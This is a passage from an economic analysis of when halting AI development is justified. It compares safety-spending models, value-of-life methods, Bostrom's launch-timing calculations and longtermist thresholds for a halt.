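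The best level of spending is the one where the last dollar spent on safety brings exactly as much benefit as it would have brought as consumption. If s is the share of GDP spent on safety, this condition is

**s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life**

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is expressed as a multiple of yearly consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 per person each year, so a $10 million life is worth roughly 180 years of consumption. To illustrate the condition, Jones takes an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by 180 gives 0.018, so spending would be about 1.8% of GDP.

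The first safety measures should achieve more than later ones, so effectiveness is not constant and the full model needs more inputs. The baseline case assumes a 1% risk of extinction that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. The optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

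Changing one input at a time gives the following results:

| Change from the baseline | Optimal spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% |

The future generation in the last row is as large as today's population. Jones values each of its members at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, because they have their whole lives ahead of them. This triples the value at stake but only almost doubles the spending, because as people give up more of their income, each further dollar is harder to give up and removes less risk. A simpler calculation that ignores most of these effects gives 40% of GDP for the baseline instead of 15.8%.

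Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including a risk between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 33.1% of the runs, the best choice was to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose. When the risk could be as high as 10%, average optimal spending rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs with no spending fell to 12.8%.

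The baseline result has a problem, in that the spending costs about four times as much as the reduction in risk is worth. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years uses up 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. Jones values the life that a person would still have ahead of them after the ten years at about 120 years of consumption, so this reduction is worth about 0.4 years of consumption.

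The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model treats the decade as one period, so a 15.8% cut in consumption lasts ten years. But it measures the value of life in years of consumption when it should use decades. If the value is entered as 12 decades instead of 120 years, the best spending in the baseline case is zero. Spending 15.8% would then be optimal at a risk of 10%, because the risk and the value of life affect the result only through their product. Spending nothing would probably be best in most of the simulated cases too.

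Jones's simpler argument avoids this problem. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that is roughly 5–10% of income a year. This is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk, and they should pay less if the money would remove only part of it.

The inputs can also be applied to a halt. Jones's 1% is an overall chance of extinction, so it corresponds to p × q rather than to q. A halt that removed half of this risk would prevent an expected loss of 0.005. This is half the reference cost, so a halt at that cost would not be justified. But it is about 13 times the cost of a halt priced at 4% of one year's GDP, which would clearly be justified. For a risk of this size, the decision depends almost entirely on what the halt costs.

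Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, doubts that spending on safety and slowing AI down are separate choices. In a discussion of Jones's paper, Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect AI development. If so, the cost of safety measures includes some of the cost of a halt, and Jones's budget leaves that part out.

### What a small cut in the risk is worth to one country

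In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley ask whether a specific set of measures to reduce the risks from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI would pass the cost–benefit test that US agencies already use. They want a case for these measures that works even for voters who care nothing about future generations. They expect the measures to cost less than $400 billion over a decade.

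They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. The world population is below nine billion, so if everyone is equally likely to be among the dead, each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. If the measures lower the chance of one by 0.1 percentage points, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.

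Shulman and Thornley then choose cautious values. They use $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range at the time, which gives a benefit of $1.27 trillion. They also assume that the government pays all the costs up front and that the benefit comes only after ten years. US agencies discount future benefits, and at 7% a year, the highest rate they consider, a benefit ten years away is worth about half as much as the same benefit today. This reduces the benefit to $646 billion, which is still well above the $400 billion cost.

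The estimate that the measures would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points has the weakest support. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds that match what we know about ours and asking whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They think so, and consider 0.5 percentage points a better estimate. No data could confirm either figure. The measures would break even at about 0.06 percentage points, so the conclusion holds if the cautious estimate of 0.1 is somewhat too high, but not if it is twice the true value.

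Most of the money would go to biological defence. The breakdown allocates up to $10 billion of a projected total of about $320 billion to AI safety and governance. The calculation therefore supports research and preparation that cost far less than a halt. Discounting would also matter less for a halt. If the danger is two years away rather than ten, a 7% rate reduces the benefit by only about 13%.

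### From one-in-10,000 risks to the death of everyone

The EPA says its rules typically reduce people's risk of death by up to 1 in 1,000 a year. Applying the same value per life to a catastrophe that might kill everyone is a large extrapolation. People who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death could not pay $10 million to avoid certain death, because hardly anyone has $10 million. Americans as a group could not pay a century of GDP either.

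The amount people would pay to avoid a risk should therefore rise more slowly than the risk. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites calculations by James Hammitt, an expert on the VSL, that a person would give up $990 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk and $9,210 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 risk. The value per expected death falls only 7%, from $9.9 million to $9.2 million. The drop is larger at pandemic-sized risks. Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020) calculated in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths* that avoiding the deaths would be worth 28% of a year's consumption if Covid killed 0.44% of people, and 41% if it killed 0.81%. An 84% increase in the risk raises the payment by only 46%.

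At still higher risks, the amount people would give up to remove the risk approaches everything they have. In one model in Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), cutting an immediate 10% risk of extinction to zero is worth giving up at least 70% of consumption every year, partly because survivors can expect great prosperity from AI. However great people believe the danger to be, the figure cannot exceed 100%.

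This limit concerns money, not how bad death is. A 10% chance of dying takes away ten times as much expected life as a 1% chance, but each further dollar becomes harder to give up. The severity scale, on which everyone's death counts as 1, can therefore stay as it is, and only the conversion of economic costs into lives needs care.

Converting lives into dollars is fairly safe when the halt is cheap. At 4% of one year's GDP, a halt costs about $3,800 per person. At the threshold probability of an explosion, the halt is worth just that much, so at $10 million a life it lowers each person's risk of death by about 1 in 2,700. Agencies use the value of a statistical life (VSL) for risks of this size. If an explosion is more probable than the threshold, the halt prevents a larger risk. Each further reduction in risk may be worth less, but the total value still rises, so the case for halting gets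 no weaker.

An expensive halt is harder to judge. In dollars, the reference cost is $100,000 per American, which is more than GDP per person, and the corresponding reduction in risk is 1%, ten times the top of the EPA's range. A dollar value taken from small risks is unreliable for a reduction this large. The reference cost avoids this problem because it is defined in deaths, but the problem remains for anyone who calculates the cost of a halt from lost income.

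People's ability to pay may also be the wrong measure. People can pay only a limited amount to escape a risk, but they might demand any amount before accepting one. Many people would take $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, but hardly anyone would take any sum for certain death. Someone who lets a dangerous explosion continue imposes a risk on people who did not agree to it. If the right measure is the compensation those people would demand, large risks are worse than the VSL implies, and the threshold for a halt is lower.

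Another difference is that statisticians can measure the risks people face in dangerous jobs, whereas estimates of AI risk range from near zero to very high. Lashkari raises the possibility of ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds, and gives a rule for it, which is to choose the action with the best result under the worst plausible probabilities. Someone who finds any catastrophe chance between 1% and 30% plausible would then use 30%. At the reference cost, with everyone's life at stake and a fully effective halt, their threshold would be 3.3%. If they used 1% instead, it would be 100%. The rule is very cautious about AI, but its user should also consider the worst plausible cost of a halt. If that is ten times the reference cost, the threshold based on a 30% chance of catastrophe rises to 33%.

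### Whether many deaths at once are worse

A calculation with a constant VSL treats a 1% chance that all 330 million Americans die as just as bad as the certain death of 3.3 million, because the expected death toll is the same. Many people would disagree. Lashkari asks in one slide whether human extinction is the same as the death of all individuals.

The EPA lists "ordinary/catastrophic" among eight features of a risk that affect how people perceive it. But its scientific advisers found enough evidence to adjust only for timing, such as by discounting later deaths. They suggested making all other adjustments only in side calculations that test how much the result would change.

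One reason to count extinction as worse is that it would also take away people's children, friends and country, which people who buy a smoke detector expect to outlive them. The EPA notes that people are often willing to pay more for safety when it also protects others. But including this concern for others risks double counting. A mother who cares about her son's safety usually also cares about what he has to pay for it, so adding her concern to the benefits means adding it to the costs as well. Shulman and Thornley accept that the two then cancel out. Her concern changes the result only if she cares more about his survival than about the other things he would spend the money on.

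On the other hand, extinction could be slightly less bad per death for people now alive than an ordinary disaster, because nobody would be left to grieve. When 3.3 million people die, many millions of others lose a parent, a partner or a child. Survivors may also face an economic collapse. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2019) find that it would be worth giving up at least 10% of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics, partly because of the risk of a deep recession. Multiplying deaths by the VSL excludes these losses, so it understates the severity of catastrophes that people live through. It also leaves out the outcomes Lashkari mentions in which nobody dies, such as mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of power.

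People may find extinction uniquely bad mostly because of the lost future rather than the deaths themselves. In the survey by Schubert and colleagues, more participants judged extinction uniquely bad when they were thinking about the long term, which suggests this. Someone who counts only people now alive should leave out the lost future. If they still think a death in an extinction is twice as bad as an ordinary death, S is 2 and the 10% threshold falls to 5%.

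### Counting one country or the whole world

Shulman and Thornley count only American lives, as a US agency might. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so this leaves out about 96% of the deaths in an extinction. Whether this omission distorts the decision depends on who pays for the halt.

Suppose the United States halts AI development alone and loses 4% of one year's GDP, while other countries lose nothing. That cost is worth 124,000 lives. Comparing it with the 330 million lives in the United States gives the threshold of 0.38%, while comparing it with the 8.3 billion lives worldwide gives about 0.015%, roughly 25 times lower. But other countries would also lose something if new products and medicines came later. If their losses were as large relative to their populations, counting the whole world would multiply both the cost and the benefit by 25, and the threshold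 would again be 0.38%.

A government that considers only its own citizens will therefore be too reluctant to halt when its country bears most of the cost and the whole world benefits. Shulman and Thornley propose that countries share the cost. They value the benefit to Americans of lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points at $646 billion, so a measure that did this for $1 trillion would be too expensive for the United States alone. It would be worthwhile for a group of countries that split the cost. The same would be true of a halt, provided that each country trusted the others to do their part.

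Shulman and Thornley also see a moral case for including foreign lives directly. They point out that the Biden administration counted harm to people abroad when it estimated the cost of carbon emissions. People in poorer countries can afford to pay less for safety, so if the dollar value of a life followed income, their deaths would count for less. US agencies do not value American lives this way. The EPA's advisers support raising the VSL as the whole country gets richer, but not adjusting it for differences in income between people. Measuring the loss in deaths, and counting each death equally, applies that principle across borders.

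### Lives or years of life

A child who dies in a catastrophe loses more years than a 90-year-old does. Some economists therefore divide the VSL by the average number of years people have left and count years of life instead of lives. The EPA does not recommend this method, which assumes that every year is worth the same. Some studies contradict that assumption. The evidence on age is mixed. In many wage studies the VSL peaks around middle age, while other studies find no clear pattern or find that people pay more for safety as they get older.

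Attempts to value lives differently by age have also met opposition. In 2003 the EPA provoked an outcry by applying a "senior discount" to the value of lives of people over 65. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to value children's lives at twice the adult figure, but it withdrew the guidance in February 2026. In its Federal Register notice (2026), the commission objected that the evidence came from a handful of surveys and that the value of a person's life would halve on their 18th birthday. It has gone back to one value for all ages.

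Shulman and Thornley's result holds by a much smaller margin when they count years of healthy life. At $100,000 per year, their 0.1 percentage point reduction is worth about $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000, a threshold US researchers often cite for medical treatments, it would be worth half as much, and the full set of measures would cost more than it is worth. Shulman and Thornley argue that the $50,000 figure is out of date and that better-founded estimates are higher.

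For a halt, the choice between counting lives and counting years matters most when its victims differ in age from those of the catastrophe. Extinction would kill people of all ages, who have about 40 years left on average, while delayed medical progress mainly kills people who are already old or ill. Suppose the reference cost consisted entirely of deaths from such delay, and each victim would otherwise have lived another ten years. The cost is 0.01 and the threshold 10% if we count lives, but counting years reduces both to a quarter, which puts the threshold at 2.5%. This assumes that the delayed cures would restore an ordinary lifespan. If a successful explosion let people live much longer than they do now, the old and ill would lose far more than ten years.

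## Setting the loss against the benefits of an explosion that goes well

An intelligence explosion that might kill everyone might also produce medicine that lets people live far longer than they do now. For someone who counts only people now alive, the longer lives can outweigh the risk of death, and then halting is a mistake even if catastrophe is likely. Bostrom has worked out this argument in the most detail. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. A patient who refuses the operation will die of the disease, so even a high risk of dying in surgery can be worth taking. Similarly, everyone now alive will die within decades unless something changes.

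### Launching now or never

The simplest of his models has only two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Without superintelligence, people now alive have about 40 years left on average. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

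**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

This holds as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The limit is much lower if the benefit is smaller. If superintelligence gave people 60 years instead of 40, launching would raise life expectancy only if the risk was below 33%. If each of those years was also twice as good as a year now, the limit would be 67%.

In this condition, x is q, the chance of catastrophe, not p, the probability that an explosion is under way. The condition covers only extinction. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be even higher.

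On the severity scale, everyone's death is a loss of 1, which here stands for 40 lost years per person. A success that adds 1,360 years per person is a gain of 34 on the same scale. If q is the probability that an unhalted explosion ends in catastrophe, the net loss is q − 34 × (1 − q). With q at 10%, this is about −30, so a permanent halt would be wrong even if an explosion were otherwise certain and halting had no other drawback. (This formula already subtracts the longer lives from the loss, so they can't also count as a drawback of halting.) If success adds only 20 years per person, the gain is 0.5, and the net loss becomes positive once q exceeds one third.

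### Why a temporary halt looks better

These results apply to a permanent halt. If AI development resumes after two years with the danger removed, most people still get their longer lives, and only those who die in the meantime miss out. But each person would then lose 1,400 years of life in a catastrophe instead of 40, because they would otherwise have lived to see the safe launch.

Bostrom's models represent the 40 remaining years as a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year. At that rate, almost 5% of people die during a two-year halt, and the average person can expect about 1,334 more years, including the two years of waiting. Going ahead at once gives an expected 1,400 × (1 − q) years. If an explosion is certain, the halt is better whenever q is above 4.7%. Never launching, by comparison, is better than going ahead at once only when q is above 97%.

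Even a threshold of 4.7% is probably too high. The models spread deaths evenly over time, which gives a death rate of 2.5% a year. But most people now alive will die decades from now, and only about 0.75% of the world's people die each year. At that rate, the halt is better when q is above 1.3%.

The action thresholds below use the reference cost of 0.01 and assume that the halt removes the whole risk:

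| Catastrophe chance (q) | Longer lives ignored | Safe launch after two years, 2.5% die a year | Safe launch after two years, 0.75% die a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 33% | Never halt | 1.7% |
| 5% | 20% | 11% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 5% | 0.2% | 0.15% |

Life extension can thus eliminate the case for halting if the halt turns into a permanent ban, or make it many times stronger if the halt makes a later launch safer. The result is sensitive to how much safer the launch becomes. With a 10% risk and a 2.5% death rate, a halt that removes only half the risk has a threshold of about 6%, not 0.5%.

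### How long to wait

A halt could last more or less than two years, and the risk will not drop to zero on a fixed date. In his timing models, Bostrom assumes that safety research lowers the risk by a constant percentage each year, and calculates the delay that gives people now alive the most expected life.

Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers it to 18%, which raises the chance of surviving the launch from 80% to 82%, a relative improvement of 2.5%. But about 2.5% of people die during that year at the model's death rate. The gain and the loss almost cancel, and the best delay is only eight months. With a higher initial risk, the same rate of progress removes more percentage points a year, so the best delay is longer.

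Bostrom then adds three complications, one after another:

- **A 3% discount rate.** A year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year of life today.
- **Better lives.** Each year after a successful launch is twice as good as a year before it.
- **Diminishing value.** Doubling the discounted total of good years makes a life only 1.67 times as valuable, a figure in line with studies of how people value their own survival.

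The top row of the table, calculated from his formulas, gives the highest risk at which launching at once beats never launching. The other rows show the best delay and come from his results.

| Initial risk and yearly safety progress | Years of life only | With discounting | And better lives | And diminishing value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch-or-never limit | 97% | 44% | 72% | 61% |
| 5% risk, 10% progress | None | None | None | None |
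| 20% risk, 10% progress | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 20% risk, 50% progress | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% risk, 1% progress | None | 29 years | None | 4.4 years |
| 50% risk, 10% progress | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% risk, 1% progress | 14.3 years | 76 years | 27 years | 32 years |

Discounting matters most because it shrinks the benefit of an explosion that goes well. At 3% a year, 1,400 more years of life are worth only about 33 of today's years, while the 40 years people already expect are worth 18, so losing those 40 years is serious. Better lives restore part of the benefit and make delay more harmful. If each further gain is worth less than the last, people are more careful with what they have.

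The best delay is longest when the risk is very high and safety research is slow but still useful. If research is fast, it is soon finished, and if it achieves almost nothing, there is little point in waiting for it. In other cases the best delay is usually under ten years.

Some risk remains even if the launch is delayed for the best length of time. With all three complications, if the initial risk that everyone dies is 50% and research cuts it by 10% a year, the best plan is to launch after 8.4 years, when the risk is still 21%. If research halves the risk every year, the risk at the best launch date is about 4%.

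The death rate of 2.5% distorts these delays too. In the simplest timing model, replacing it with 0.75% in Bostrom's formula lengthens the best delay for a 20% risk and 10% progress from eight months to about 11 years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it suggests that his delays are short in large part because of deaths that would mostly happen much later.

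### The case for a late pause

Bostrom thinks the timing of a pause matters as much as its length. Before anyone has built the dangerous system, safety researchers have to work with weaker ones and guess which findings will carry over. Once it exists but is not yet in wide use, they can test it directly and use its abilities to speed up their own work. He expects rapid progress then, followed by diminishing returns.

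In one of his scenarios the capability already exists. The risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first three to four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that and then 2%. A 20% risk would fall to about 10.5% after 1.3 years. The best pause lasts under four months if the initial risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80%. In each case the pause ends just as safety progress slows down.

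The same reasoning can favour reaching the capability sooner and then pausing before launch, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the capability is five years away, the initial risk is 20%, and safety research lowers that risk by 5% a year until the capability arrives. If developers could reach the capability immediately, their best plan would be to do so and then pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise would.

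The pause should be longer if something other than superintelligence lowers the death rate. If the capability already exists and the risk is 50%, an immediate fall in the death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 15 years with a discount rate of 1.5%. If early AI systems instead doubled the death rate by making the world more dangerous, the best pause for a 20% risk would shrink from 1.3 years to under seven months.

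Safety tests can lengthen or shorten the pause before launch. Bostrom models a decision-maker who does not know whether the initial risk is 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between. The decision-maker tests the system each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system's chance of failing equals the current risk. When the capability arrives after five years, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk, because good results justify an earlier launch.

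The argument for a late pause assumes that the developers can keep the finished system under control while they study it. In a runaway explosion they could not, and rushing to build the system could use up the time in which a halt was still possible. The argument therefore supports halting at the last moment when people are still firmly in control. Nobody knows when that moment will come, and halting a year too early would do much less harm than halting a week too late.

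### Who gains from haste

The delay that is best for the population as a whole can be far from best for a particular person. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom assumes for the future, so they would lose practically no years of life to a two-year halt. An older person with a 6% chance of dying each year has a 12% chance of dying during the halt. If an unhalted explosion carried a 10% risk of death that the halt would remove, the 20-year-old should want the halt and the older person should not.

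People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose from a gamble and more to gain from a better world. Many theories of fairness give extra weight to those who are worst off, and Bostrom concludes that such theories favour an earlier launch. He considers the opposing view that about 70 years is a full life and further years add little, which would favour the young and justify longer delays. He rejects it because old age is unappealing now due to illness and loneliness, which the new medicine is supposed to cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

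### Higher incomes instead of longer lives

The benefits look smaller if a successful explosion makes people richer without lengthening their lives. Charles Jones studied this case in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his model, AI raises consumption every year but also carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and society must decide when to stop using it. As people get richer, further consumption adds less to their lives, while the lives they are risking become more valuable. The best time to stop is when another year of growth no longer justifies the risk of extinction that comes with it.

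Suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, that the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, and that a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. How long society should run the AI then depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption is worth as much as the one before, society should run the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is 33%. If each doubling is worth only half as much as the last, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is up by 57% and the total risk is 4%. Economists consider both assumptions reasonable, and it would be hard to tell from people's behavior at ordinary incomes which one is right.

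Longer lives change this result, as Bostrom notes in his summary of Jones's work. In the more cautious case, where even unlimited consumption has a finite value, people should accept an extinction risk of at most about 7% in exchange for unlimited consumption. This assumes that their consumption would otherwise grow by 2% a year, that they discount the future at 1%, and that they have a 1% chance of dying each year. If AI also halves their yearly chance of dying, the limit rises to about 30%. Extra money is worth little to people who already have plenty, but extra years remain valuable, especially prosperous ones.

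Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* puts more weight on the danger. In some of its cases, a typical person would rather not develop such AI at all. It also finds that it can be worth giving up at least 70% of consumption to remove a 10% risk of extinction. This shows that the prospect of prosperity makes a dangerous launch more attractive relative to no launch, but also increases what people should pay to remove the danger first, because it makes a safe launch more valuable.

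### A gamble imposed on people who refuse it

Nobody could opt out of an intelligence explosion the way a heart patient can decline surgery. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the argument for launching early never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which he doubts would be given. He expects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a guess, not a survey result, but if it is anywhere near right, a limit of 97% is a poor guide to what people want.

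When Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, raised a similar objection in an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that working out the trade-offs is useful whoever makes the final decision. A patient who makes the final decision about an operation still wants to know the odds. He added that the real decision will probably come from a far from ideal process, so people need to know which way to try to influence it.

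A halt also raises a problem of consent. One participant in the discussion argued that someone who dies because a government delayed a cure has been harmed, whatever the government calls it. But a halt imposes the smaller risk. At the present death rate, about 1.5% of people would lose their chance of a longer life during a two-year halt, and most of them would have died in those years anyway. If an unhalted explosion carries a 10% risk, it exposes everyone to a danger almost seven times as large. People can also change their minds about a halt later, provided that it does not become a permanent ban.

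Another participant pointed out that, in the launch-or-never model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of a randomly chosen 97% of people. Most people would find it monstrous to kill 97% so that 3% could live for 1,400 years. But the gamble is worse in at least one respect, because it would probably leave no survivors to carry on. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not when it is acceptable. He also thinks there may be moral differences between killing people on purpose and allowing technology to continue, and between unequal chances and unequal outcomes. His reply answers the charge that he endorses a 97% risk, but it also means that we cannot use the limit to decide whether to halt.

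### Caring about children and the survival of humanity

People alive today want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. Kulveit's list includes happy lives for their children, a world that does not end, and a world they can understand. A present-generation valuation can include these wishes because existing people hold them, but the models leave them out.

Bostrom thinks concern for family roughly cancels out, because grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren might accept a faster launch for their grandparents' sake. This reasoning applies to love between people who are all alive today, but not to the wish that humanity should continue, which he agrees would need a separate analysis. In 2003 he himself argued that very long delays can be worthwhile if future generations count.

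Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called it sociopathic to base public decisions on a view that is indifferent to humanity's survival. He argued that nearly any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone then alive went on to live a happy life. Bostrom replied that governments behave more as if they cared about current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. Both claims can be true, because people can care much less about future generations than about themselves and still care enough to change how long a delay is best.

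One participant rebuilt the simplest timing model to estimate how long people would delay the launch if they were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. If the risk starts at 20% and safety work reduces it by 10% a year, people who care only about themselves do best to wait eight months, and can then expect 1,120 more years of life. Waiting 11 years instead leaves them with about 1,008 years and cuts the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. Across the range of risks and rates of progress in the model, the same sacrifice delayed the launch by at least four years. The recommendation to hurry therefore depends on people giving almost no weight to anything but their own years of life.

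Habryka also argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to disaster. Suppose a generation with 40 years left to live saw a 1 in 1,000 chance that some risky project would raise that to 1,400. By the launch-or-never rule, it should have accepted an extinction risk of up to 3.3%. If 20 generations in a row had taken such a gamble, humanity would have had only about a 50% chance of surviving. Superintelligence may offer much better odds of longer life than any past project, but the rule still lets each generation gamble for its own benefit without counting the loss to the next.

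### Whether the longer lives would arrive

The figure of 1,400 years depends on superintelligence curing ageing quickly and on everyone getting the cure. Several participants in the discussion doubted that everyone would benefit. If only 5% of survivors got the longer lives and the rest kept their 40 years, average life expectancy after a success would be 108 years, and the launch-or-never limit would fall from 97% to 63%. The average is also a poor guide here, since 95% of people would take a large risk without gaining any years.

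How soon the treatments arrive matters little to someone who values all years equally. If they arrived 20 years after the launch, the limit would still be 95%. But with a 3% discount rate, the same delay lowers the limit from 44% to 21%, which is within the range of risks that many experts take seriously. Clinical trials and manufacturing take years today, and Bostrom expects them to hold back medical gains from AI that falls short of superintelligence. A superintelligence might find ways to shorten both.

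Other routes to longer life would weaken the case for haste. One critic complained that Bostrom calculates the effect of a medical breakthrough without superintelligence but never estimates how likely it is. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, and noted that progress has so far been slow. Others suggested cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that current methods already preserve people well enough to be revived, but that few people would choose them. If weaker AI systems speed up research on ageing during a halt, the harm from waiting falls before the halt ends.

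The models also treat death as the worst that can happen. Some participants feared a world in which a few people control superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If the medicine that makes a successful explosion so attractive extended lives to 1,400 years, this outcome could be much worse than dying at once. Its severity would then be well above 1, even for someone who counts only people now alive.

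## Counting future generations in the loss

A longtermist valuation also counts the future lives that a catastrophe would prevent or make worse. Bostrom meant to repeat his timing analysis for someone who puts existential risk first, but left that for future work.

Let F be the value of all future lives, if no catastrophe prevents them, divided by the value of the lives of everyone now alive. If the future is worth a hundred times as much as the present generation, F is 100. With d as the harm to living people and f as the share of the future's value destroyed, the severity of a catastrophe is

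**S = d + f × F**

The present-generation valuation is the case where F is zero. When F is large and f is close to 1, the second term dominates.

### Bostrom's case against haste

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) opens with an apparent argument for settling space quickly. Stars are burning energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support people. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, we would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives for every second we delayed settling them. If computers could run conscious minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

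Bostrom nevertheless concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses only a tiny fraction of what they could support, while an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. If the usable future lasts a billion years, 1% of it is 10 million years. A utilitarian should therefore accept a delay of more than 10 million years to lower existential risk by one percentage point.

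Suppose that an unhalted explosion has a 30% chance of ending in existential catastrophe (q = 0.3) and that a two-year halt removes half of this risk (a = 0.5). If an explosion is certain, the halt lowers existential risk by 15 percentage points, which would justify up to 150 million years of delay. The halt lasts only two years, so it would be worthwhile even if the probability of an explosion were about 1 in 75 million. The delay is the only downside of the halt included in this comparison.

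Bostrom's argument needs only two assumptions and does not require utilitarianism. The first is that the value of lives adds up, so that a billion good lives are worth far more than a thousand. The second is that a life counts the same whenever someone lives it. He thinks the conclusion holds even if both assumptions are only partly true.

### How many people the future could hold

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill collect estimates of the number of future lives. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, start from scenarios by the researcher Toby Newberry, some of which include digital minds, meaning conscious beings that run on computers. Dividing the number of lives by the 8.3 billion people now alive gives F:

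| Scenario | Future lives | F |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity stays on Earth for a million years | 10¹⁴ | 12,000 |
| The same, with digital minds | 10¹⁸ | 120 million |
| Humanity settles the Solar System | 10²⁷ | About 10¹⁷ |
| Humanity settles the Milky Way | 10³⁶ | About 10²⁶ |
| The same, with digital minds | 10⁴⁵ | About 10³⁵ |

This calculation of F treats a whole future life as equal to what remains of a present one. People now alive have lived about half their lives on average, so counting years instead of lives would roughly double F.

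The expected number of future lives depends almost entirely on the largest scenario someone takes seriously. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number. A 0.01% chance that humanity fills the Milky Way adds 10³² lives, far more than all the Earthbound scenarios combined. Greaves and MacAskill therefore think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴. They also test their argument with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴, for readers who do not want to rely on small chances of speculative futures.

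Even the lowest of these figures depends on slightly optimistic assumptions. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper derives it from a 0.1% chance that humanity survives on Earth for another billion years, with 10 billion lives in each century. At the high end, *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021) estimates about 10³⁰ lives, or 10²⁸ on very pessimistic assumptions about space settlement and digital minds. Greaves and Tarsney's *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* gives 10¹⁶ as a typical estimate from the lower end of the range. That estimate puts F at about 1.2 million, so one million is fairly modest by longtermist standards.

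### The simple longtermist threshold

With the reference cost of 0.01 for a two-year halt, q = 0.3 and a = 0.5, someone who ignores future people should halt if the probability of an explosion is above 6.7%. If extinction also destroys a future with F = 100, the threshold falls to 0.07%. If F is one million, the threshold is 0.01 / (0.5 × 0.3 × 1,000,000), or about 7 in 100 million. A probability that small is hard to distinguish from zero, so this calculation would justify a halt on almost any sign of trouble.

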